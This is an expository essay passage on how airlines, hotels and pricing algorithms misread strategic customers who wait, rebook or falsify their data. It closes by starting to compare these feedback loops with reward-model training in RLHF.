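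Marsh and colleagues found that fares seldom fell. They recorded fares on Google Flights for eight routes, once a week in the last two months before departure and once a fortnight before that. Only 50 of the 519 combinations of route and departure date showed a fall in the fares of either the airline or its competitors, though weekly readings can miss cuts that last only a few days. On the airline's website, people who bought in the last week paid 95 per cent more than those who bought over a month ahead.

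The search data are hard to interpret because few customers would have gained by waiting. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that only 8 per cent would have paid less by delaying their purchase, whereas 62 per cent would have paid less a week earlier. If all of these customers had been strategic and had known every future fare, about 92 per cent would still have bought at once. We would therefore expect about 90 per cent to finish searching in a day, as they did, whether nearly all customers were strategic or hardly any were.

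Many of the travellers may not have known a week earlier that they would need to fly, so the 62 per cent figure is not evidence of carelessness either.

### Hurrying to beat a deadline

When fares are rising, a customer who thinks ahead should buy sooner. Airlines often require passengers to buy cheaper tickets at least 21, 14, 7 or 3 days before departure, and fares tend to jump after each deadline. If travellers know this, purchases should bunch just before the deadlines.

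Hotle, Castillo and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of advance purchase deadlines on airline consumers' search*, looked for this bunching in an online travel agency's data on 60 US routes in late 2007. Allowing for other influences, they found about 3.5 more searches for a given route and departure date the day before the 14-day deadline than the day after it, and about 2.7 more for the 21-day deadline. They compared the days on either side because automated programs that check competitors' fares produced a huge number of searches on the deadline days. Purchases, which such programs don't make, peaked seven days before departure and dropped the next day.

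Hotle and colleagues think that travellers were changing their travel dates. Somebody who wants to leave in 13 days may notice that a flight in 14 days is cheaper and book it instead. Flexible-date search tools make this easy by showing fares for neighbouring days. Changing dates this way requires no foresight, so it is closer to picking the cheapest open fare than to waiting.

Some of the bunching may have nothing to do with fares. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that searches and bookings also bunch seven days before departure on routes without a seven-day deadline. Perhaps many people plan trips exactly a week ahead. Some customers may also have learned about the deadline on other routes and wrongly assumed that it applies everywhere, in which case they were still thinking ahead.

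Marsh and colleagues report that families and people arriving from comparison sites tend to search well before departure, and suggest that these customers may expect fares to rise. But families would probably plan early anyway.

### What rising fares hide

An airline can't learn from its sales under rising fares how many customers would wait for a late cut. Consider a flight with plenty of seats and 100 leisure travellers who start looking two months ahead. Of these, 80 would pay up to 250 dollars and 20 would pay up to 110. The early fare is 200. If the late fare is 400, all 80 buy early, whether they are strategic or myopic, and the airline earns 16,000 dollars. If it instead cuts the late fare to 100 on every such flight, and strategic customers have come to expect the cut, the results depend on how many there are:

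| Strategic share in both groups (per cent) | Early sales, late fare 400 | Revenue, late fare 400 (dollars) | Early sales, late fare 100 | Revenue, late fare 100 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 16,000 | 76 | 17,600 |
| 25 | 80 | 16,000 | 60 | 16,000 |
| 50 | 80 | 16,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

The cut pays if less than a quarter of customers are strategic and loses money if more are. But the airline's existing records would be the same in all three cases, however many flights they covered. A brief trial would also mislead the airline. On the first flights with a late cut, customers would still expect the fare to rise, so 80 would buy early, the other 20 would take the late fare, and the airline would earn 18,000 dollars regardless of how many customers were strategic.

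In the terms of performative prediction, the airline knows its distribution map only for policies close to the one it has used. Researchers who estimate demand from its sales have the same problem. Williams assumes that customers either buy or leave when they first look. He acknowledges that if airlines also use rising fares to shape expectations, his estimates may overstate the number of business travellers and understate how much they care about price. A leisure traveller who buys quickly because she expects the fare to double can look like someone who cares little about price.

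The 2005 data used in *Are Consumers Strategic?* are more informative, because fares then fell often enough to give people a reason to wait. They suggest that a minority of travellers did wait, though the estimated size of that minority depends heavily on how much foresight one assumes travellers have. The falls were irregular and hard to predict. People who ignored them might still wait for a cut that came before every departure, just as regular shoppers learn the date of a yearly sale. The share of travellers who behave strategically is therefore likely to change with the airline's policy, and a share of 10 per cent under rising fares could become much larger if the airline regularly cut fares late.

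The airline data are good evidence that rising fares give most customers little reason to wait, but much weaker evidence that few customers would wait if they had a reason to.

### A change that could tell the two apart

A natural experiment could help measure waiting if it changed the late fares customers expect on some routes for a reason unrelated to demand there. For example, an airline that regularly cuts fares at the last minute might take over a rival that never did, and start making the same cuts on the rival's routes. If early fares stayed the same, researchers could compare early bookings on those routes with early bookings on similar routes that the takeover didn't affect.

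Early bookings should change little at first, because travellers would still expect fares to rise. Over the following months, as people learn about the cuts, early bookings should decline if many customers are strategic and hold steady if few are. With 50 early bookings per flight and only random variation between flights, about 125 flights in each group would usually be enough to detect a 5 per cent decline. Real demand varies more than that, so a study would need more flights, spread over many routes and at least a year.

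Fare-prediction websites change what customers can foresee rather than what airlines charge. *Fare Prediction Websites and Transaction Prices* (Mantin and Rubin, 2016) studies these sites as a possible source of strategic behaviour among airline customers. If such a site covered some routes before others, researchers could check whether purchases on the covered routes dropped whenever it predicted a fall in fares. That would provide direct evidence on the assumption about foresight, which is the uncertain step in the Orlando estimates. But if fares on those routes rarely fell, researchers would still learn little about how travellers would respond to regular late cuts.

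An airline could also run its own trial. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which an airline varied the price of choosing a seat across passengers and set separate prices for early and late purchase. When both prices moved together, the ratio of early to late purchases hardly changed. To learn about waiting, the airline would have to change only the late price and tell passengers in advance. Fares would be harder to vary between passengers than seat charges, because travellers compare fares and tell each other about bargains. The airline would do better to assign whole routes at random to the new pricing rule and keep it in place long enough for regular passengers to notice.

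## Hotels, where a booking can be cancelled and made again

Many hotels let guests cancel free of charge until a deadline, often a day or two before arrival. A guest can therefore book a room now and, if the price falls, cancel and book again at the lower price. Hotel researchers call this "book and search".

A guest with a refundable booking can wait for a price cut without risking a sell-out or a higher price, unlike an air traveller who waits without a ticket. Because she books as early as a myopic guest would, the airline researchers' method of looking for a dip in sales before a price cut would not detect her waiting, which shows up only later, as a cancellation.

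### What the option to rebook is worth

Suppose a refundable room costs 200 dollars, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the hotel will cut the price by 40 dollars before the cancellation deadline. The option to rebook saves the guest 0.3 × 40 = 12 dollars on average, but she has to keep checking the price whether or not it falls. If she would pay 5 dollars to avoid that effort, the option is worth 7 dollars to her.

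The option to rebook also affects which rate she should choose. *Sticky price for declining risk* (Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia, 2024) used 25 million room prices from about 3,500 hotels on Booking.com and found that the right to cancel costs roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the full price. Suppose the 200-dollar room costs 175 dollars if it is non-refundable. A guest who never rebooks should choose the refundable rate only if there is more than a 12.5 per cent chance that she will cancel the trip. A guest who watches the price expects to pay 188 dollars if she travels. Ignoring the effort of watching and rebooking, she should choose the refundable rate if her chance of cancelling the trip is more than about 7 per cent.

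Lacetera and colleagues also found that the premium hardly changes as the check-in day approaches, which gives guests another way to save. A guest can book the refundable room two months ahead, wait until she is sure of travelling, then cancel just before the free-cancellation deadline and rebook at the non-refundable rate. She saves 25 dollars even though the hotel never cut a price. The hotel could prevent this by withdrawing the non-refundable rate before that deadline.

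The chance of a price cut depends on the date of the stay. Rust and Cho (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Hotel Pricing*, studied 37 months of reservations and cancellations at a luxury hotel in a large US city. On quiet dates, the hotel's price generally fell as the stay approached. On busy dates, when managers expected to sell out, the price could rise steeply in the last few days.

Rust and Cho also estimated a model of the hotel's pricing problem, choosing its parameters so that simulated prices and bookings resembled the real ones. The model implies that the hotel should not cut its price in the last days before a quiet date unless its competitors do. In practice, the hotel mostly set its price a fixed percentage below its competitors' average, so its price cuts would often have coincided with theirs. Guests could then rebook at either the same hotel or a rival. Like the airline analysts who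 inflated their forecasts, the hotel's managers thought that their pricing software set prices too low, and they regularly overruled it.

### One stay, two bookings

A guest who rebooks appears in the hotel's records as two bookings and one cancellation. Suppose 100 guests have booked refundable rooms at $200. The hotel then cuts the price to $160, which attracts 10 new guests. Without the cut, it would have earned $20,000.

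| Guests who rebook | Bookings recorded after the cut | Cancellations recorded | Guests who stay | Revenue (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 110 | 21,600 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 110 | 20,800 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 110 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 110 | 100 | 110 | 17,600 |

Each guest who rebooks at the lower price makes the price cut look more popular but reduces what it earns. A forecasting program that counts new bookings without matching them to cancellations would overestimate how many customers book late and how much they care about price, and would recommend more late cuts. Subtracting cancellations from bookings gives the right number of extra guests, but to work out what the cut earned, the hotel must also subtract the 40 dollars it loses on each guest who rebooked.

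Rebooking also distorts cancellation forecasts. If 20 guests rebook, the hotel records 20 cancellations out of 130 bookings, or 15 per cent, although nobody has called off a trip. A hotel that expected 15 per cent cancellations on every date would accept about 118 bookings for 100 rooms. If it then kept its price constant, nobody would have a reason to rebook, and all 118 guests might arrive.

If every guest rebooked, the hotel would need more than 25 new guests to gain from the price cut. Rebooking therefore discourages such cuts, much as a price guarantee does, but only if the hotel knows about it.

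### Cancellations followed by a cheaper booking

Kmiecik and Antonio (2026), in *Cancel, rebook, save*, looked for rebooking in 2.2 million reservations at 628 Portuguese hotels and other lodgings from 2022 to 2024. They searched for a cancelled reservation and a cheaper new one for the same property, arrival date and number of guests, made no more than a minute apart. They found 18,519 such pairs, or 0.94 per cent of all reservations and 7.55 per cent of cancellations. The share of reservations rose from 0.67 per cent in 2022 to 1.09 per cent in 2024.

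The new booking was on average 22.63 euros a night cheaper, or 17 per cent. The total difference was 1.24 million euros, less than 0.2 per cent of the value of all reservations. A few properties did much worse, and one lost more than 60,000 euros. Rebooking was most common outside the tourist season, which fits Rust and Cho's finding that prices fall on quiet dates.

Kmiecik and Antonio regard their count as a lower bound. They chose the one-minute limit to avoid matching strangers' bookings, because the data contain no guest identities. A person who cancels by hand could easily take longer, and one who moves to another hotel leaves no matching pair. But some of the pairs may have nothing to do with price cuts. The records don't include the room type or the cancellation terms, so a guest who switched to a smaller room, or gave up the right to cancel, would look the same as one who found a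 lower price for the same room. Nearly half of the rebookings came within a week of the original booking, when guests might also have had second thoughts about the room.

The figure of 0.94 per cent is also a poor measure of how many guests would rebook to save money, because it includes reservations for which the price never fell. If the price fell after one booking in ten, about 9 per cent of the guests who could have saved money by rebooking did so.

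Another approach is to test whether guests who paid more are more likely to cancel. Urrea, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *The Effect of Pricing on Cancelations at a High-End U.S. Hotel*, found that a 50-dollar increase in the booking price raised the hazard of cancellation by 16 per cent. The hazard is the chance that a guest who still has a booking cancels it on a given day. After adding nearby competitors' prices to the analysis, they estimated that guests' continued search for a better price accounts for 27 per cent of the effect, so most of it must have other causes. For instance, a guest with doubtful plans gets more money back by cancelling an expensive room than a cheap one.

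They calculate that the hotel could lose as much as 11 per cent of its high-season revenue by ignoring the effect of price on cancellations. This figure is far higher than the loss in the Portuguese data, but it comes from a single expensive hotel and covers cancellations of every kind. Pricing models often omit the effect. In *Mean Field Games in Dynamic Ticket Pricing with Overselling and Cancellations* (2026), a model of ticket sales, cancellations depend on the number of bookings but not on the price.

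Mir, Tortella and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding booking cancellations*, analysed more than two million hotel bookings in Mallorca from 2021 to 2024. They also found signs of strategic behaviour around penalty deadlines and opportunities to rebook. Guests who booked moderately far ahead were more likely to cancel than those who booked very early or very late.

### Services that rebook automatically

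Software can watch prices for customers. Tingo, an online travel agency from TripAdvisor, originally monitored its customers' refundable bookings and rebooked them whenever the price dropped. Pruvo and HotelSlash offer similar services to travellers, and Tripbam offers one to travel agents and companies.

None of these studies measures how many guests use such services. The best independent sign of their use comes from the Portuguese data, where the cancellation and the new booking came within a minute of each other. Kmiecik and Antonio think this timing points mostly to automated systems. They add that when travel agents rebook, they often keep the savings. A guest who never thinks about future prices can therefore cost the hotel as much as a strategic one if her agent uses rebooking software.

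Masiero, Viglia and Nieto-Garcia (2020), in *Strategic consumer behavior in online hotel booking*, tested whether automatic rebooking changes what people choose. They interviewed 382 visitors to Hong Kong and gave each ten choices between a non-refundable room and a more expensive one with free cancellation. The choices varied in price, the time left before the stay, the chances of a 20 or 40 per cent price drop, and whether a service would rebook the room automatically.

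The researchers divided the visitors into four groups by their answers. They called 9.4 per cent "strategic gamblers", who cared most about possible price drops and automatic rebooking. They called another 23 per cent "moderately strategic". The largest group, at 37 per cent, mainly wanted protection against a change of plans.

In one simulated case, free cancellation adds 20 per cent to the price, so a 100-dollar room costs 120. The price then has a 40 per cent chance of falling by 20 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of falling by 40 per cent, so a customer who rebooks after a drop pays about 101 dollars on average. At these odds, the strategic gamblers chose free cancellation only if the rebooking was automatic. They needed better odds if they had to watch the price themselves. Automatic services could turn people who now find the effort too great into strategic customers.

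These groups don't show how many guests actually rebook. The choices were hypothetical, and the interviewers told people the odds of a price drop, which real guests have to guess. The shares also depend on the researchers' decision to use four groups.

A hotel can't easily pick out strategic guests by whether they book directly or through an agency, either. In Hong Kong, 39 per cent of the strategic gamblers had booked directly, compared with 17 per cent of all the visitors, though there were only 36 gamblers. Yet guests in general cancelled only 10.6 per cent of direct bookings in 2025, but 21.8 per cent of those made through online agencies, according to figures from the software company Cloudbeds reported in Hospitality Today's *the booking window is not a commitment its a placeholder*.

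### What hotels have tried

Hotels have responded with cheaper non-refundable rates, as the industry site Hospitality Net reports, and with stricter cancellation terms. In the example with the 200-dollar room, a 40-dollar cancellation fee would remove any gain from rebooking, but it would also penalise guests whose plans had changed. An earlier cancellation deadline reduces the gain without a fee. If only a third of the price cuts came before the new deadline, the option to rebook would be worth 4 dollars instead of 12.

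Hotels seem to prefer earlier cancellation deadlines to higher penalties. Riasi, Schwartz and Chen (2019) found in *A Paradigm Shift in Revenue Management?* that hotels were experimenting with stricter deadlines but did not appear to be raising penalties.

Hilton's experience suggests why hotels are cautious. Churchill, in *How will evolving hotel cancellation penalties and pricing structures impact travel buyers?*, reports that the chain ran a deliberately blunt test of a change to its cancellation policy, and that its chief executive said customers hated it. Hilton then introduced flexible, semi-flexible and non-refundable rates, with the flexible one a few percentage points above its old standard rate. On a 200-dollar room, an extra 3 per cent is 6 dollars, half the value of the option in the example, so a guest who doesn't mind watching prices would still gain by paying it.

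Altin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Go Moderate! How Hotels' Cancellation Policies Affect their Financial Performance*, compared more than 500 US hotels and found that those with moderate cancellation policies had better financial results than those with lenient or strict ones. But the hotels chose their own policies, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of hotel that choose moderate ones.

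Stricter terms may also fail with guests who enjoy hunting for bargains. *Consumers vs. Revenue Managers?* cites work by Schwartz and Chen suggesting that common revenue management policies could encourage these guests to keep hunting and so reduce revenue.

Kmiecik and Antonio suggest changing the price cuts themselves. A hotel could limit late cuts to 10 or 15 per cent unless many rooms were empty, or offer discounts only to members or on non-refundable bookings. Guests who are sure of their plans could still switch to the discounted non-refundable rate. Kmiecik and Antonio also suggest offering a credit or a free breakfast to guests who notice a lower price, and they recommend testing these measures in experiments.

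### Measuring the share of strategic guests

The airline studies estimate what share of travellers are strategic, but none of this work does the same for hotel guests. Researchers would need records that link each guest's bookings across hotels and websites, along with the room type, the cancellation deadline and every price on offer after the guest booked. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* uses some of this kind of data. It combines all the bookings and prices at nine European hotels over 14 months with an algorithm's recommended prices to estimate how temporary price changes affect sales.

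The hotel would also have to cut prices for reasons unrelated to demand, ideally on dates chosen at random. Suppose some guests booked a date at 170 dollars and others at 200, and the hotel then cut the price from 200 to 180. Only those who booked at 200 could gain by rebooking. If 12 per cent of them cancelled in the following week, and only 4 per cent of those who booked at 170 did, that would suggest that about 8 per cent of the guests who booked at 200 cancelled to save 20 dollars. Researchers could check the result against dates without a cut, in case people who book at higher prices cancel more often anyway.

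Testing larger price cuts would show how many more guests respond to a bigger saving. The experiment would still miss people who wait without booking.

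## Pricing algorithms that learn from customers who react

A hotel that varies its prices at random to see who rebooks is experimenting on its customers. A pricing algorithm experiments on customers continually, because it can learn how demand responds to price only by trying different prices. Customers who notice the changes may behave differently than they would at a steady price.

One common design, the switchback experiment, alternates between two prices. As *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) explains, customers who arrive at the high price can wait for the low one. Their waiting reduces recorded demand at the high price and inflates it at the low price.

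Suppose 100 people visit a shop each day. At a constant price of 50 dollars, 50 of them buy, and at a constant 45 dollars, 55 do. A permanent cut would therefore lower daily revenue from 2,500 to 2,475 dollars. Now suppose the shop alternates the two prices daily, and 20 of the customers who would have bought at 50 dollars wait a day for the lower price. The shop sells 30 units at 50 dollars, for revenue of 1,500 dollars, and 75 units the next day at 45 dollars, for 3,375. It would wrongly conclude that the cut more than doubles its daily revenue, and a longer experiment would only make it more confident.

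### A waiting customer looks like a lost sale

In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) studied this problem with a simulated online florist. The florist sells bouquets for $50 and glass vases for $20, and has 15 bouquets to sell in a season of 20 periods. In each period, a program called the agent chooses a discount for customers who buy both products and a bid for a search advertisement. The agent has no advance information about how many people an advertisement will attract or how much they will pay.

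The agent starts with a list of 125 possible markets, from almost inactive to very strong, and the best plan for each, worked out in advance. It keeps a probability for each market. In every period it draws one market at random according to these probabilities, follows that market's plan, and updates the probabilities from the resulting clicks and sales. Statisticians call this method posterior sampling.

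The random draws stop the agent from settling on a wrong answer too early. In one test, advertising paid well, but the starting probability that it would was only 2 per cent. A simpler program that always acted on its average estimate never bought an advertisement, so it never collected evidence that it was wrong. It lost 465 dollars a season out of a possible 826. Its policy was performatively stable, like that of an airline that has stopped protecting seats. The agent that drew a market every period first advertised in its third season, on average.

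Mohammadi then let customers wait for a better discount. They judge what to expect from recent discounts. A customer who would gain u dollars by buying now waits if

u < φ(d̂ − d) / (1 − φ),

where d is today's discount, d̂ is the larger discount she expects next, and φ is her patience, the fraction of a gain that she still counts when it comes one period later. Suppose the discount has dropped to 8 dollars and she expects it to return to 10. With a patience of 0.6, she waits if buying now would gain her less than 3 dollars. With a patience of 0.9, she waits if it would gain her less than 18.

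Half of the customers who wait come back without clicking on the advertisement again. The agent learns only from what people do after a click, so it records the first visit as a lost sale and does not count the later purchase.

A simpler case shows when this does harm. Suppose 60 per cent of visitors want to buy, and a program must choose between this true figure and a weaker market in which 40 per cent do. If one buyer in ten waits, the recorded share of visitors who buy is 54 per cent, and with enough data the program will settle on the right figure. If one in four waits, the recorded share is 45 per cent, and with enough data the program will settle on 40 per cent instead. It will settle on the wrong figure whenever more than one buyer in six waits.

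For one of the florist's weak markets, Mohammadi calculated that the dividing line was 27.5 per cent of buyers waiting if the agent's plan stayed fixed. In simulations of that plan, the true market's probability stayed at 100 per cent until 32 per cent of buyers waited, and was zero by 45 per cent. When the agent chose its own discounts, the true market's probability after 300 seasons fell to 29 per cent when customers' patience was 0.9, and to zero when it was 0.99. Mohammadi compares this to spiral-down, in which the misread customers switch fares instead of waiting.

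The remedy is to keep one discount for the whole season, so customers gain nothing by waiting. The table shows revenue in the weak market as a percentage of what a fully informed seller would earn if no customers waited.

| Customers' patience | Discount free to change | One discount per season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.6 | 98.3 | 94.1 |
| 0.9 | about 80 | 94.1 |
| 0.99 | 69.4 | 94.1 |

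In this market, a fixed discount costs 5.9 per cent of the best attainable revenue when nobody waits, and is worthwhile only when customers are very patient. The agent can still adjust its advertising while the discount is fixed. In the strong market, the fixed discount costs nothing, because every customer would pay more than the list price for a bouquet and the best discount is 5.40 dollars in every period.

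An agent that is free to change its discount can misjudge even the strong market. It assumes that every visitor there will buy a bouquet, so it gives a visit without a sale zero probability. In 63 of 200 simulated runs with very patient customers, early changes in the discount led at least one customer to wait instead of buying. A single visit without a sale made the agent rule out all the strong markets, and revenue in those runs settled about 8 per cent below the best.

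These simulated customers consider only what has already happened, so a discount that grows steadily through the season never makes them wait. The simulation therefore leaves out shoppers who hold off for the end-of-season sale. The simulated customers also start each season with no memory of the last one. Real customers who remembered a season of large discounts might wait for another, even if the discount stayed constant within each season.

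### Refusing a good offer

A shop that recognises returning customers can raise the price for those who accepted its last offer and lower it for those who refused. A customer who knows this may refuse a price she would otherwise accept. Because she wants the product on both visits, she loses a purchase by refusing, rather than just delaying it as someone who waits would.

Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, analyse a seller that offers the same product to the same buyer twice and cannot commit to its second price. Suppose buyers value the product at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars each time. If they are all myopic, the seller should start at about 57 dollars, then charge 57 again if the buyer accepts and 29 if she refuses. This earns an average of 57 dollars over the two rounds, compared with 50 dollars from a constant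 price of 50.

A strategic buyer who values the product at 80 dollars gains 46 by buying twice at 57. If she refuses the first offer, she pays 29 in the second round and gains 51. Every buyer with a value between 57 and 86 dollars gains more by refusing the first offer. If all buyers were strategic and the seller kept these prices, its average revenue would fall to 33 dollars.

A seller that expects this behaviour starts at 30 dollars, then charges 60 after an acceptance and 30 after a refusal. It earns 45 dollars, still less than if it ignored what it learned and charged 50 both times.

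The seller does worst when the population includes both strategic and myopic buyers. Patel and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about 44 dollars when 63 per cent of buyers are strategic. Myopic buyers each bring in more money, but their presence also makes refusals more convincing, because a buyer who refuses might be unable to afford the price. Strategic buyers exploit this doubt to get lower prices.

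Earlier research found a worse result for sellers when buyers return indefinitely. If all the buyers are strategic and reasonably patient, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always charges the lowest value any buyer might place on the product, even if that is zero. Buyers refuse any higher price because accepting it would lead to far higher prices later.

Patel and colleagues show that this last outcome is impossible if even a few buyers are myopic, because the seller could always charge those buyers something. They also give an example of a better equilibrium. Buyers are equally likely to value the product at $1, $10 or $20, and each round counts two-thirds as much as the one before. The seller first asks for $2. Strategic buyers accept only if they value the product at $20, and they then pay $10 in every later round. The others refuse and pay $1 in those rounds.

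A buyer with a value of 20 dollars gains 38 dollars in total whether she accepts or refuses the first offer. The seller earns 8.67 dollars. It would earn 3 dollars if it always charged 1 dollar, and 20 dollars if it could commit to a fixed price of 10 dollars. In effect, the seller pays its best customers to identify themselves. The same equilibrium exists when no buyers are myopic, so the theory alone can't be used to predict which outcome a real seller should expect.

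### Buyers who alter what the seller sees

Other customers alter the information the seller sees about them. Hannak and colleagues reported in 2014 that the retailer Home Depot charged Android users more. A browser plug-in can disguise the device. In *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, each buyer weighs the lower price against the effort of altering this information.

Suppose a shop gives each visitor a score, and each point adds 2 dollars to what the shop expects her to think the product is worth. Visitors with a true score of 50 value the product at 100 dollars on average, with individual values spread evenly from 50 to 150 dollars. The best price for these visitors is 75 dollars, which three in four accept, so the shop earns an average of 56.25 dollars per visitor.

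Under this rule, each point she takes off her score lowers the price by 1 dollar. If taking off s points requires effort she values at s²/20 dollars, her best choice is to take off 10. That takes effort she values at 5 dollars and lowers the price to 65 dollars. The shop then earns 55.25 dollars on average, 1 dollar less than before.

More data doesn't shrink this loss. As Zou, Li and Zheng point out in *SALE* (2026), a seller can know exactly how true features relate to value and still set the wrong price if it applies that knowledge to false ones. The shop loses 1,000 dollars on a thousand visitors and a million on a million. (If everyone takes off the same ten points, it could repair the error by refitting its formula to the false scores. That would not work if some visitors found their scores much easier to change than others did.)

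With several features, the buyer reports

x = x⁰ − A⁻¹βg′,

where x⁰ stands for her true features, β for the effect of each one on her value, g′ for the rise in price per extra dollar of expected value, and A for how hard the features are to change. In the example, β is 2, g′ is one half and A is 0.1, which gives the ten points. A seller that knows these quantities can work backwards. It adds 20 dollars to the value that the reported score implies, and charges 75 again.

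Buyers still falsify their scores after the correction. If the visitor reported her true score of 50, the shop would still add 20 dollars and charge her 85. Each point she takes off her score still saves her a dollar, so she keeps falsifying it, spending 5 dollars of effort to pay the original price.

To estimate β, the seller needs some data from buyers who report their scores truthfully. It can collect this data by setting prices at random for a while and telling buyers so. Faking a score then takes effort and can't lower the price, so buyers have no reason to do it. In the simulations in *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, this phase covered 141 of the first 200 buyers but only 1,131 of a later batch of 12,800. With the correction, the seller's total loss grows with the square root of the number of buyers, so quadrupling the number of buyers only doubles the loss.

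If the seller doesn't know how hard the features are to change, it can compare what the same person reports during and after a random-price phase. In the simulations, this worked when one buyer in a thousand or fewer appeared both during and after that phase. But these buyers consider only the current price. A buyer who expects the seller to remember her honest score has a reason to falsify it during the random phase too, just as Patel and colleagues' buyers refuse prices they can afford.

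The method also did better than uncorrected pricing on data from 208,805 US car loan applications between 2002 and 2004. This was only a partial test, because the researchers had to simulate both the borrowers' manipulation and their responses to new prices.

Random prices cost the seller a lot of money when they range from zero to the most that anyone would pay. Zou and colleagues reduce this cost by separating features that the seller can verify from those that buyers report themselves. A car insurer, for example, can check an applicant's claims history but may have to take her word for her mileage. Their algorithm uses only the verified features to choose a narrower range of random prices for each buyer, because buyers would again gain by lying if it also used the reported ones.

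Suppose a buyer values a policy at 120 dollars. If the insurer picks a random price between 0 and 200 dollars, with each price equally likely, she buys 60 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of 200 is 120, her value. If her claims history shows that her value lies between 90 and 150, the insurer can pick from that range instead. She then buys half the time, and 90 plus half of the range's width of 60 is again 120. By Zou and colleagues' variance formula, the insurer needs less than a tenth as many such buyers to get the same precision with the narrower range, and it also avoids charging very low prices. But if her value lies outside the range, the estimate will be wrong, so the algorithm widens each range to allow for errors in its earlier estimates.

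Both methods assume that buyers understand how the seller sets its prices and believe the seller when it announces that a price is random. Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of this research, that people seldom have full information about the rules they react to. Some buyers would disguise themselves out of habit during an experiment, and their data would mislead the seller.

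### Committing before the seller has learned

Mohammadi's florist gains from keeping its discount fixed when customers are patient, and Patel and colleagues' seller would gain from keeping its price fixed. *Responsive pricing of fashion products* (Aviv, Wei and Zhang, 2019) compares a fixed price with one that responds to early sales, and finds that the advantage of the fixed price grows as the share of customers who are strategic rises.

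They also find that when all customers are strategic, giving the seller more opportunity to learn tends to make responsive pricing less worthwhile. One reason is that customers, by buying or waiting, can influence what the seller learns, as Aviv pointed out in the abstract of a 2012 seminar at the MIT Operations Research Center.

In the earlier hit-or-flop example, customers could make a hit look like a flop by all waiting to buy. A seller that opened at 67.50 dollars would earn 1,333 dollars on average if it fell for this, and 1,500 if it ignored early sales and charged 37.50 next. A seller that understood why sales were low would not make this mistake, but an algorithm that assumes customers are myopic would.

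Aviv and colleagues found that one form of flexibility, restocking quickly during the season, works particularly well with strategic customers. They argue that it gives the seller an implicit threat that encourages customers to buy early at full price.

A seller can also restrict its prices without fixing them, for example by only ever lowering them. Birge, Chen and Keskin (2025), in *Markdown Policies for Demand Learning with Forward-Looking Customers*, study a firm that follows this rule over a season without knowing when customers will arrive, what they will pay or how far they look ahead. Birge and colleagues construct markdown policies that come close to the best possible profit under many kinds of forward-looking behaviour. The policies gather information sparingly and avoid using up the market in the early periods. This caution makes sense because the firm can't reverse a price cut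 made as an experiment, and customers who buy at the lower price are no longer there to pay a higher one.

In Chicago Booth's *How Old Navy Could Have Avoided a Plus-Size Mess*, Birge suggests that such a policy might have helped the clothing chain Old Navy notice weak demand for its new sizes within weeks and mark them down sooner. Birge made this judgement in hindsight, and the chain never tried the policy.

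### What airlines, shops and shopping agents do

Mohammadi's agent has not yet been tested on real customers. Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, still relies on accurate simulators to succeed. For the florist, for example, a standard trial-and-error program with no model of demand needed 6,500 simulated seasons to come within 5 per cent of the best revenue in the strong market. No shop could train a program for that many real seasons, so it would have to use simulated customers. A simulator built from past sales would reproduce whatever customers expected when those sales were made.

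Some companies already set prices with AI. In July 2025, Delta Air Lines' president told investors that the airline used software from the Israeli company Fetcherr for about 3 per cent of its domestic fares and aimed to reach 20 per cent by the end of the year. When US senators asked whether the software tailored fares to individuals, Delta replied that it did not set individual prices from personal data and had no plans to do so. If that is true, Delta's passengers would gain nothing by disguising themselves, though they could still wait for a lower fare.

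In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative reported that shoppers on the grocery service Instacart saw different prices for the same product in the same shop, with gaps of up to 23 per cent. Instacart said these were random tests that did not use personal data, but it ended them later that month. The feature-correcting algorithms need random prices of this kind to learn. The episode suggests that customers may not accept such prices, even when they are set without personal data.

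Customers have new software too. In November 2025, Google and Amazon each introduced a tool in the United States that lets a shopper set a target price and automatically buys the product once its price falls that low. Rebooking services do something similar for hotel rooms.

We can still only predict how price-watching tools will affect sellers. They make it almost effortless to watch a price, so more customers will probably wait, which should strengthen the case for steady prices. Sellers would also face customers who never miss a brief price cut, which would make switchback experiments even less reliable.

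But a customer who leaves an order to buy at a named price also leaves a record, unlike one who waits silently. If the 20 people who waited in the switchback example had left orders at 45 dollars, the shop could have seen that their purchases were delayed sales, not extra ones. The shop would need the company that runs the shopping agent to share those orders. Shoppers who knew that the shop could see their orders would also have a reason to name a price below what they were willing to pay.

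## Reward models retrained on the outputs they helped to shape

AI developers also learn from people's choices. They record which of two chatbot answers a person prefers and use these records to train the chatbot. People then compare its new answers. Like an airline, the developer sees people choose only among options that its own earlier decisions produced.

### The RLHF loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person called a rater picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

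P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, the rater should prefer A 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point lead, the figure is 88 per cent. This is the multinomial logit of the airline choice models, with two options and no way to leave without buying.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores. The chatbot's way of choosing outputs is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

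average score − τ × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point in training, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. In iterated RLHF, the new policy generates the next pairs of answers and the cycle repeats.

| | Airline | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in use | Protection levels | The chatbot's way of choosing outputs |
| What people choose between | The fares open when they look | Two answers to the same prompt |
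| Record | Tickets sold at each fare | The answer the rater preferred |
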